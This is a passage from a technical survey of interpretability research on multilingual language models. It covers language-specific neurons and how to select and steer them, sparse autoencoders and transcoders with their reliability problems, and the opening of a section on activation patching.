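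Researchers can also force neurons on. Llama 2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. Tang and colleagues raised the activation of neurons tied to the question's language to their average for that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 73% to 90% for French. GPT-4's scores for the content of the answers changed much less, rising from 4.16 to 4.28 for Indonesian and falling slightly for Vietnamese.

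### Which layers the neurons are in

In Llama 2 70B, the second of the 80 layers had about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. The similarity between the hidden states of translations showed the opposite pattern, rising in the early layers and falling towards the end. Both results fit the shared-middle account, in which the language-specific components are at both ends of the model.

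Other models match only half of the prediction. In BLOOM 7B, Tang counted 74 language labels in the first 20 layers combined and 1,837 in the 30th and last layer. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and two Aya Expanse models, and found few language-specific neurons in early layers. In Llama 3.1, most were in layers 17 to 28 of 32. One possible reason for the difference from Llama 2 is that its small vocabulary splits many non-English words into pieces, which early layers seem to help join. But the studies also used different languages and texts. Early layers could still do conversion without language-specific neurons, either through neurons that fire in many languages or through attention.

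In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024), Zhao and colleagues extended the search to attention. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, Zhao's team found specialised units in both early and late layers. Deactivating these units reduced performance in the corresponding language, while fine-tuning them on a limited amount of text improved multilingual ability.

Differences in script make all of these counts harder to interpret. In Llama 3.1, Gurgurov's team found 681 neurons for Chinese, 781 for Hindi and 1,492 for Tibetan, many more than for languages in Latin script. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three-quarters of each language's total. Tibetan was the only language in the set written in Tibetan script, so a neuron that responds to the characters would get a very low entropy even if it had nothing to do with Tibetan words or grammar.

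### Neurons as language detectors

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, tested how well a single neuron separates one language from the others. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each text. They used this average as a score for whether a text was in a given language, such as French, and calculated the score's average precision. Suppose three French texts rank first, second and fourth by a neuron's score, with a German text third. The share of texts that are French, counting from the top of the ranking down to each French text, is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The average precision is the mean of these shares, 0.92.

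With 500 French texts among 3,000, a neuron whose activations rank the texts randomly has an average precision of about 0.17, and one that ranks every French text last has about 0.09. Kojima and colleagues kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, because a neuron whose activation is reliably low on French texts also identifies French. Both groups were mostly in the first and last few layers.

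Unlike LAPE, this score doesn't depend on whether the activation passes zero, so a neuron that averages 0.3 on French texts and 0.2 on all others can get a perfect score. It also differs from LAPE by penalising sharing. If a neuron is equally active on French and Spanish, the Spanish texts mix with the French ones at the top of the ranking, and the neuron scores poorly for both languages. In XGLM 564M, the neurons of any two languages overlapped by less than 5%, but the criterion partly guarantees this. The two studies also choose from different sets of units. Kojima and colleagues count 1.36 million neurons in Llama 2 7B, nearly four times as many as Tang and colleagues.

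To make the model write in a particular language, the researchers fixed the selected neurons at their median output for that language and generated 100 texts from an empty prompt. The table shows how many texts were in the intended language, averaged over the six languages.

| Model | No change | Highest 1,000 forced | Lowest 1,000 forced | Both forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% |
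| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5% | 15.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% |

Neurons with low activation on text in a language can matter more for generating that language than neurons with high activation. When researchers tried to make BLOOM write Chinese, forcing the 1,000 highest neurons produced Chinese in 1% of texts, while forcing the 1,000 lowest produced it in 89%. With both groups forced for German, BLOOM wrote German in 86% of cases, although its listed training data include no German. Some German may have been present in documents labelled as other languages. Forcing up to 1,000 or 10,000 neurons generally helped, but forcing more made the sentences incoherent.

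### Neurons that change class between examples

LAPE and average precision give each neuron a fixed label. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) classified neurons separately for every example. They gave BLOOMZ 7B, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, the same input in ten languages and measured each neuron's activation at the last token. They called a neuron all-shared if its activation was positive in all ten languages, partial-shared if it was positive in two to nine, specific if it was positive in only one, and non-activated if it was positive in none.

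Almost no neuron kept its class across a whole test set. Wang and colleagues see this as contradicting earlier work with fixed labels, but a stable firing rate would produce the same result. Take the neuron with rates of 0.40 in French, 0.05 in Hindi and 0.05 in English, and suppose that it fires independently in each language. On a given example it would be

- non-activated with probability 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 54%
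- specific to French with probability 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 36%

and in some other class the remaining 10% of the time. It would keep changing class although its preference for French never changed. What the result does rule out is a switch that is on for every French input and off for everything else. (Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason why other researchers look for language-specific sparse features instead.)

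Wang's team then set each class to zero during XNLI, a sentence-inference test. The table gives accuracy in German and English.

| Neurons set to zero | Share of all neurons | German | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.8% | 53.8% |
| All-shared | 9.85% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| Partial-shared | 10.30% | 40.4% | 52.9% |
| Specific | 3.12% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| Non-activated | 76.73% | 31.6% | 36.6% |
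| Random | 15% | 41.8% | 53.1% |
| Random | 75% | 28.7% | 36.0% |

XNLI has three possible answers, so a model that guesses should get about 33% right. A score of 3.5% suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers, which is different from failing to understand German. The low score therefore may not mean that nearly all of the processing happens in neurons that every language shares.

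The random control is also weak because all-shared neurons have positive activations in every run by definition, while most random neurons have activations near or below zero, so setting the random ones to zero changes much less. A fairer control would match the size of the activations. On the other main task, question answering from edited facts, even the random control did a lot of damage. Setting a random 5% of neurons to zero cut Russian accuracy from 30.6% to 0.8%, while setting the specific neurons to zero left it at 30.4%.

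The experiment is more convincing about the specific neurons. Removing them hardly affected XNLI accuracy in German or English. This is compatible with Tang's results, because a model can lose the ability to write good German and still be able to choose among three English labels.

### What firing rates miss

A firing rate counts only whether each activation is above zero, not how large it is. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 2 and 3 on French text and between 0 and 1 on Spanish and English text. Its activation perfectly separates French from the other two languages, but the neuron fires on every token in all three, so LAPE assigns it the maximum entropy. LAPE also ignores differences among the small negative values that Llama's activation function can output, because it counts them all as inactive.

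*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole distributions of activations instead. If p_k(v) is the density of activation value v on text in language k, the overlap between two languages is

S(k, k′) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k′(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. For example, if French activations are spread evenly from 1 to 3 and Spanish ones from 2 to 4, each distribution has a density of 0.5 and the two share the range from 2 to 3, so the overlap is 0.5.

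For each neuron, the method divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between them is as small as possible. If that overlap is below a cut-off, about 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group, which can be one language or a set of related ones.

The researchers tested the neurons by setting them to zero and, separately, by replacing each activation with the neuron's average over the other six languages. The table shows the on-target damage in Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text for neurons assigned to a single language. The damage is the rise in average negative log-probability per token, in nats, so a rise of 1.47 multiplies perplexity by about 4.3.

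| Language | Neurons: LAPE / overlap | Damage from zeroing: LAPE / overlap | Damage from replacing: LAPE / overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 / 188 | 0.004 / 0.011 | 0.004 / 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 / 27 | 0.280 / 0.006 | 0.332 / 0.009 |
| French | 822 / 780 | 0.121 / 0.297 | 0.141 / 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 / 616 | 0.066 / 0.165 | 0.075 / 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 / 199 | 0.406 / 0.881 | 0.918 / 1.662 |
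| Indonesian | 1,057 / 915 | 0.239 / 0.419 | 0.336 / 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 / 247 | 1.724 / 0.834 | 2.169 / 1.596 |

The study's main result is that, with replacement, the overlap method does 4.9 times as much on-target damage per neuron as LAPE, averaged over the seven languages. With zeroing, the ratio is only 2.4, so about half of the advantage depends on the intervention.

Replacement favours the overlap method because the method picks neurons whose activations differ between languages, and replacement moves them by that difference. To check whether the size of the move explained the damage, the researchers moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss in the target language by an average of 0.013, which was no more than in other languages. Moving the selected neurons raised the loss by an average of 1.198 in the target language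 and only 0.006 in other languages. The choice of neurons clearly matters, though 4.9 is a rather generous estimate of how much.

Replacing a language's neurons also lowered its accuracy on Belebele, a reading test with four answer options, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the LAPE neurons. Other languages' accuracy hardly changed. The model started at 47%, and guessing gives 25%, so it lost about a fifth of its accuracy above chance.

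### The English neurons

LAPE found few English neurons in either Llama 2 or Llama 3.1, and changing them did almost nothing. The overlap method found 188 in Llama 3.1. Replacing their activations did a lot of damage to the model's English, but setting them to zero raised the loss by only 0.011.

These neurons have an average activation of 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in other languages, and 70% of them average below zero on English. Setting them to zero therefore keeps them close to their average on English text, while setting them to 0.69 gives them their average value for other languages. The name "English neurons" is debatable, since they may work more like a signal that the text isn't English. The damage may come from giving the model a false signal rather than from removing anything it needs for English.

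The steering results fit this interpretation. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 switch from English to another language by setting the English neurons to their average activation for other languages and the target language's neurons to their average for that language. The output was in the target language 75% of the time when they used the English neurons with negative averages, but only 1% of the time when they used LAPE's 61 English neurons. For switching from other languages to English, LAPE's neurons worked 97% of the time and the negative ones 71%. Kojima and colleagues similarly found that neurons with low activations can control the output language.

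### A joint group for Chinese and Japanese

Chinese is the exception in the table. It has only 27 neurons of its own, and replacing them did almost no damage. The overlap method assigned 93% of the Chinese-related neurons to groups shared by several languages, most often to the group shared by Chinese and Japanese. Replacing the 232 neurons in that group raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. The same pair formed the largest group in Aya-23 8B, and the results in Llama 3.1 70B were similar.

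Shared characters are the most likely explanation. Tang and colleagues had already seen damage spread between the two languages, and they counted it as an off-target effect. Whether that label fits depends on what the researcher means to target. A neuron that handles characters common to both languages is used in both, so it will look unselective in a test that requires one language per neuron.

The overlap method also works when neurons are chosen by the product of their gate value and second value, which is what Llama passes on to the residual stream. LAPE largely fails there because the product is positive about half of the time in every language, so firing rates barely differ between languages. The researchers measured selectivity as on-target damage divided by off-target damage. Choosing neurons by the product instead of the gate value lowered LAPE's selectivity from 22.8 to 4.5 and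 the overlap method's from 273.7 to 193.9. Off-target damage is close to zero, which makes these ratios large and sensitive to small changes in it.

### Choosing neurons by their contribution

A neuron can respond strongly to Vietnamese without affecting what the model outputs. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, therefore scored neurons with relevance propagation, the attribution method that divides an output score among the units of each layer. For every neuron they collected its relevance R over many texts in a language and calculated the kurtosis,

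kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts have extreme values. Le and Li looked for neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others.

This is an odd measure of importance because it ignores scale. A neuron with zero relevance on 99 texts and some relevance on one has a kurtosis of about 98, whether that one value is 0.001 or 1. Le and Li treat the score only as a way to find candidates and rely on switching the neurons off for evidence. They did this in Llama 2 7B with English, Chinese and Vietnamese:

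| Neurons set to zero | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 | |
| CRANE, English | 0.348 | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 | 0.475 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.078 |
| Random, matched to the Chinese set | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 | 0.153 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.455 | 0.338 | 0.383 | 0.000 |

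The score in the last column combines two quantities. If Δ is the drop in the target language, Δ_max the largest drop in any other language and S the target language's original accuracy, then

precision = Δ / (Δ + Δ_max)

recall = Δ / S

and the score is their harmonic mean. For the Vietnamese neurons, Δ is 0.3722 − 0.2233 = 0.1489, and the largest other drop is in English, 0.4579 − 0.3517 = 0.1062. Precision is 0.1489 / 0.2551 = 0.584, recall is 0.1489 / 0.3722 = 0.400, and

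score = 2 × 0.584 × 0.400 / (0.584 + 0.400) = 0.4747

as Le and Li report.

This is CRANE's best result on these tests, but it's weak evidence that the neurons are specific to Vietnamese. English accuracy also fell from 0.458 to 0.352, a drop of about half the model's margin over guessing. The score hardly penalises such damage. If the neurons had cut all three accuracies by 0.149, with no selectivity, precision would be 0.5 and the score would still be 0.444. The English and Vietnamese neuron sets also reduced English and Chinese accuracy by nearly the same amounts, so both may contain neurons that the model needs in any language.

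The Chinese set scored 0.078, below the 0.153 for random neurons, and it hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese. Support for the abstract's claim that CRANE isolates language-specific components more precisely than activation-based methods therefore depends a lot on the language.

Each language also has its own test, so differences between languages could come from the tasks. MMLU and C-Eval are mostly exam questions, while Belebele asks about a passage. Neurons that help the model use a passage would look like Vietnamese neurons here, even if they worked equally well in English. Running Belebele in all three languages would separate the two explanations, and the overlap study did use it for all seven of its languages. All three tests have four options per question, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.25. After the Vietnamese neurons were removed, accuracy on Belebele was slightly below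 that, at 0.223, and the Chinese score of 0.282 is also close to guessing. Accuracy can't fall much below guessing, so the sizes of the drops are hard to compare.

Le and Li's most convincing result came when they took the Vietnamese neurons they had found in the base model and switched them off in the chat version of Llama 2. Accuracy fell by 0.120 in Vietnamese, 0.029 in English and 0.022 in Chinese. This is much more selective, but the score was lower, at 0.432, because the Vietnamese drop was smaller. The difference between tests is still a problem here.

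In the LAPE row, switching off the Vietnamese neurons hardly changed accuracy in any language. But in Tang's experiments, switching off neurons chosen the same way clearly worsened the text Llama 2 wrote. Neurons can thus matter for writing in a language without mattering much for choosing the right answer in it.

### Changing the language and improving the answer

Gurgurov and colleagues tried to control the output language with an intervention that disturbs the model less. Instead of fixing each target-language neuron at a set value, they added its average activation b_i for that language to whatever value it already had:

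a_i ← a_i + b_i

They also set the neurons of the input language to zero or a small negative value. They then asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages and tried to make it answer in each of the other languages. With the top 5% of neurons, this worked in 55% of cases. Setting the activations to fixed values worked in 43%, and adding a steering vector (the average difference between hidden states) worked in 51%. It was easier to force answers in languages with more training data, such as Chinese and German.

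An answer counted as a success if a language classifier labeled it as the target language, even if the answer was wrong. Forcing a language sometimes changed the content as well. When the model was asked in Russian where it was from, with German forced, it replied that it came from Germany. When it was asked in French for its name, with Korean forced, it gave a Korean name.

In *Language-specific neurons do not facilitate cross-lingual transfer* (2025), Mondal and colleagues report that such neurons didn't help a model carry its ability at a task from one language to another. This is compatible with successful steering, because writing in the right language and solving the task are different requirements. If an answer in the wrong language counts as a failure, the average score is roughly

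score = L × Q

where L is the share of answers in the right language and Q is their average quality. Forcing neurons can raise L from 0.4 to 1 and more than double the score without changing Q. If L is already close to 1, there is almost nothing to gain.

In Kojima and colleagues' translation tests on Llama 2 7B, forcing the German neurons improved translations when the prompt didn't name the target language and worsened them when it did. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation and runs from 0 to 100. When the prompt asked only for a translation into "a target language", forcing raised the share of German outputs from 0% to 66% and BLEU from 2.6 to 17.7. When the prompt named German, forcing raised the share from 96% to 99%, but BLEU fell from 32.8 to 24.4. Forcing the neurons could make the model answer in German, but less reliably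 than naming German in the prompt.

The location of the neurons may be another reason. In Llama 3.1, most of them are in the later layers, where much of the content may already be settled. Boosting them could change the words used to express an answer, but it can't supply a fact or a reasoning step that the earlier layers failed to produce. More activity in late neurons therefore won't help low-resource languages if they do badly because the model fails to get their content into the shared middle layers.

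Some disagreement remains, because Gurgurov and colleagues also claim gains on tasks and contrast them with Mondal's results. They report translation scores up to 10% higher, but mostly modest improvements or no effect across translation, question answering, reading comprehension and sentence inference. A higher L could explain the translation gains. It explains gains in reading comprehension and sentence inference less well, because there the model only chooses among fixed options. Researchers could test whether those gains come from the language by boosting an unrelated language's neurons by the same amount and checking whether accuracy rises just as much.

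## Splitting hidden states into sparse features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is a problem for any method that labels single neurons. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who compared its activations on Korean and French stories might call it a Korean neuron, but switching it off could also affect how the model writes citations. To look for better units, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one meaning.

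### Why one neuron can have several meanings

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature a direction instead of a coordinate of its own. Suppose a model stores three features in two coordinates:

- French text: (1, 0)
- plural noun: (−0.5, 0.87)
- legal language: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first coordinate changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so neither has a single meaning. But the features can still be read by taking the state's dot product with each of the three directions. If only the plural noun is present, the state is (−0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves only "plural noun". If the text is also French, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and both features' dot products are 0.5, half their real strength. If all three features are present,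 the directions cancel out and no feature can be read. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, and SAEs rely on the same assumption.

### The autoencoder and the transcoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the hidden state h into feature activations f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the state from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Researchers run text through the language model, record the hidden states, and train the SAE to minimise

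‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. Researchers usually fix the columns of W_dec at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the second term just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

The penalty also makes every activation too small. For a single feature with true strength a and activation f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Gated SAEs reduce this bias by choosing which features are active separately from estimating how strong they are. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

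Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but researchers train it to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The first term of the loss becomes ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where x is the MLP's input and ŷ is the transcoder's output. A transcoder feature therefore describes a step of computation rather than something in a state, as an SAE feature does. For example, a transcoder feature might respond to a feminine noun and add a direction to the output that favours feminine adjectives. Features in a cross-layer transcoder also write to later layers, and circuit researchers link such features into graphs.

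### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann's team trained one dictionary of about 33,000 features on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and another on the middle layer of Aya-23 8B. Using annotated sentences in 23 languages, they trained a linear probe for each combination of language and grammatical concept, such as past tense in Turkish. They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each sparse feature affected each probe, and kept the 32 most influential features per probe.

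For some concepts, the overlap between languages was as high as 50%, measured as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 32 with this overlap have about 21 features in common, whereas two random lists would share 0.03 on average. One feature was influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Random lists are a weak baseline, because some features might influence almost any probe. Different concepts shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average, still well below 50%. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%, probably because words such as French "il" mark both.

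The overlap was about the same in both models, although over 90% of Llama 3's training text was English and Aya's developer chose 23 languages deliberately. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a model may not need balanced data to learn shared grammar. However, they trained both dictionaries on the same mostly English text, which may have made the two models look more alike than they are.

The researchers then removed every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages. In Llama 3, the probes' performance fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a fairly small group of features contains most of the information the probes use. But the researchers had chosen these features for their effect on the same probes, so the test measures what the hidden states contain and doesn't show whether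 Llama uses that information.

While Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, Brinkmann and colleagues set one feature to a multiple of its highest normal activation, then used probes to check whether the tense, number or gender of the translation had changed. Changing one feature was often enough to change the intended concept, and it rarely changed other concepts. For some concepts a single feature was not enough, and the researchers had to tune the strength by concept and language. Some features with a large effect on a probe seemed to have little effect on the text the model wrote.

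This is decent evidence against separate processing, at least for grammar in the middle of the model. It is less informative about whether the model uses English as a pivot. The gender examples used names and pronouns, such as "Louis" with "il" and "Charlotte" with "elle", and English marks that distinction too. Changing the gender of a noun like "neige" would be a better test, because the English word "snow" has no gender.

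### Features tied to one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for features that a model uses in only one language. They took existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, ran 100 parallel sentences in ten languages through each model, and scored feature s for language L by

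ν = (mean activation of s in L) − (average of its means in the other nine languages)

In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. Unlike a firing rate, this score takes the size of the activation into account, but it is only slightly lower when two languages share a feature. A feature with a mean activation of 20 in French and 0 elsewhere scores 20 for French, while one with a mean of 20 in both French and Spanish scores 20 − 20/9 = 17.8 for each. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

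These features respond to the preceding context as well as to the word itself. When Deng and colleagues put a Spanish sentence before a French or Korean noun, the Spanish feature became more active on that noun, especially in deeper layers and for French, while the noun's own language feature became less active. Because the Spanish feature became more active even on Korean characters, script can't fully explain its behavior.

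To remove a feature, the researchers deleted the hidden state's component along that feature's direction, as is done with a probe's direction. Removing a language's top two features raised the model's loss far more in that language than in others, though the size of the increase varied a lot between layers. In some layers, removing both French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. The off-target effect was almost zero on Japanese but noticeable on Spanish in some layers, as expected from the shared feature. Some of the damage may come from partly removing other features, because feature directions aren't at right angles and deleting one also removes part of any other that overlaps with it.

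To test steering, Deng and colleagues gave a model text in one language and tried to make it continue in another. The baseline added a steering vector to every token at one layer. Their method used three layers and added the vector only to tokens where the top two features of the original language were active. The table compares the methods across nine languages per model. Off-target loss is the loss on text in other languages.

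| Model | Higher success rate with features | Lower off-target loss with features | Largest gain in success | Largest fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | Thai, 85.7% to 90.7% | Chinese, 84.7% to 71.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 | Spanish, 82.2% to 96.2% | Arabic, 84.2% to 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | Chinese, 77.0% to 91.2% | Thai, 88.4% to 78.0% |

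The features work well for deciding when to apply the steering vector, but the vector still changes the model's output. The lower off-target loss follows almost directly from this design, since the features should keep the vector off in other languages. A simple language classifier might be able to make the same decision. The two methods also differ in the number of layers they steer, although in a related task the ordinary vector did worse when applied to more layers.

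### What a mostly English dictionary can miss

A dictionary depends on its training text as well as on the model. Turkish, for example, has a verb ending, "-miş", for events the speaker has inferred or heard about, and English has no such ending. If 0.1% of the training tokens were Turkish and a feature for this distinction would be active on 5% of those, it would be active on only 0.005% of all tokens, and leaving it out would barely increase the SAE's training loss.

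In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to test how well SAEs recover rare features. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE a dictionary of the right size. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. The experiment didn't involve languages, but a grammatical distinction found only in a language with little text in the SAE's training data would be rare in the same sense.

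A researcher who finds no feature for the Turkish suffix "-miş" can't conclude that the model doesn't represent hearsay. The information may be spread over features for other things, or it may be in the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the hidden state h and its reconstruction ĥ. Researchers can check by training the same probe on each of h, ĥ and the error. If the probe works on h and the error but not on ĥ, the model encodes the distinction and the dictionary fails to capture it. Researchers could also train a second dictionary on more Turkish text and see whether a feature appears.

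The reconstruction error can be substantial. A common measure of it is

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rec) / (L_zero − L_orig)

where L_orig is the language model's normal loss, L_rec its loss when ĥ replaces h, and L_zero its loss when zeros replace h. For Brinkmann's Llama 3 dictionary, the figure was 0.93 for English and French, 0.90 for German, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese. These numbers look better than they are, because replacing a state with zeros is so destructive. If the normal loss were 2 and the loss with zeros 12, a score of 0.81 would mean a loss of 3.9, nearly twice the normal one.

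Claims about features therefore cover only the part of the hidden state that the dictionary reconstructs, which is smaller for Chinese than for English. If removing a feature changes nothing, the model may be using the same information from the reconstruction error. Brinkmann and colleagues left this error in place when they steered translations, which avoids damaging the model but leaves anything the dictionary missed unchanged.

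The training text may also make languages appear to share more features than they do. A dictionary trained mostly on English text may have features for plural and past tense but none for distinctions that only Turkish or Finnish makes. If so, its features will tend to be ones that many languages use. Deng and colleagues list the lack of curated multilingual training text for their dictionaries as a limitation.

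### Interpretable features in untrained models

An SAE can also find features that look meaningful in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had randomized. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then tried to predict from the explanation alone which tokens activated the feature. In many settings it did about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest models.

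A random network still starts from the same vector each time it reads the same token, so an SAE can find an easily explained feature for "lion" even though the network has learned nothing. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to near chance.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that features from trained models are meaningless. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. This difference helps defend the multilingual results. French and Hebrew plurals share no tokens, so a plural feature that is active in both is hard to explain without learning. Features tied to one language could more easily appear without training, especially if the tokeniser splits that language's characters into the same few bytes. Repeating Deng's search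 on a model with random weights would show how much of the result depends on training.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In one version, they let the decoder directions move during training but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. Across their tests, these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model's knowledge, against 0.72. The restriction still leaves room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Even so, good scores on these tests are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own units.

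### Dictionaries that change between training runs

SAEs don't seem to recover a model's own units, because training runs that differ only in their random starting weights find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired up the features from such runs and counted a pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With nine runs on the much smaller Pythia 160M, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a single run misses features that another would find.

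A missing Turkish feature could thus be due to an unlucky random seed or to too little Turkish text. The objection may apply less to Brinkmann's dictionaries, because Paulo and Belrose found more agreement across seeds for gated SAEs and for smaller dictionaries. They also learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Deng and colleagues used for the two Gemma models, started from the same random seed. Finding similar features in several layers of Gemma therefore does not show that independent runs would find them too.

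Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average rate was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings more often than explanations of stable features did (38.9% against 11.3%).

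Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the space in every run, so they weren't simply noise. The SAEs had divided that part along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often, and kept nearly the same reconstruction quality. This is a practical remedy, but it could work against less common languages. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so features for a language rare in the dictionary's training text may well be among those the procedure discards.

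Boguraev and colleagues did not use sparse features in their study of shared syntax, citing the results on untrained models and on instability.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

A third objection concerns the move away from neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the MLPs they imitate. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Neuron features made up a small part of most dictionaries but about half of all feature activations in late layers. They were less common in early layers.

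Neuron features were also the most reproducible part. In a million-feature transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 features recurred in a second run, and 48% of those were neuron features. With 32,000 features, that share was 78%. Many of the other features in this type of transcoder had stayed fairly close to their random starting directions. Neuron features alone matched the MLP's response to small changes in its input about as well as the whole transcoder did.

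If this holds for multilingual text, some language features in transcoders will be the same as language-specific neurons. In the study, neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, while their weaker ones mixed more meanings. This suggests a better way to use neurons than LAPE, which treats strong and weak activations alike. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep roughly the 50 strongest activations in a layer and treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features.

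Transcoders are still useful, and some of the best evidence for this comes from the same paper. Transcoder features were much better than neurons at detecting specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of phrases, the text that most activated the chosen feature contained the phrase, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. In another type of transcoder, many features that matched no neuron recurred between runs. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three neurons in layer 22 that each had several meanings. The transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into cleaner features for the colour.

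Shabalin and Piotrowski's result is more relevant to circuits built from transcoders than to the shared grammatical features, because they used mostly English text and didn't examine SAEs on the residual stream, the kind Brinkmann and Deng both used.

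## Swapping internal states between languages

In the simplest form of activation patching, a researcher copies a whole hidden state from one run of the model into another and observes how the output changes. If a state from a French run makes a Hindi run continue with the French run's content, the two languages probably share some way of representing that content. Copying the whole state also means the researcher doesn't have to choose individual units first, as they would to switch off neurons or add sparse features, where a poor choice can hide a real effect.

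### How to patch a state

*PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with two prompts and three runs. In the source run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its hidden states. The model then completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run, called the receiving run here, repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites one of its states with a saved one:

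h(T, layer j, token i) ← h(S, layer j, token i′)

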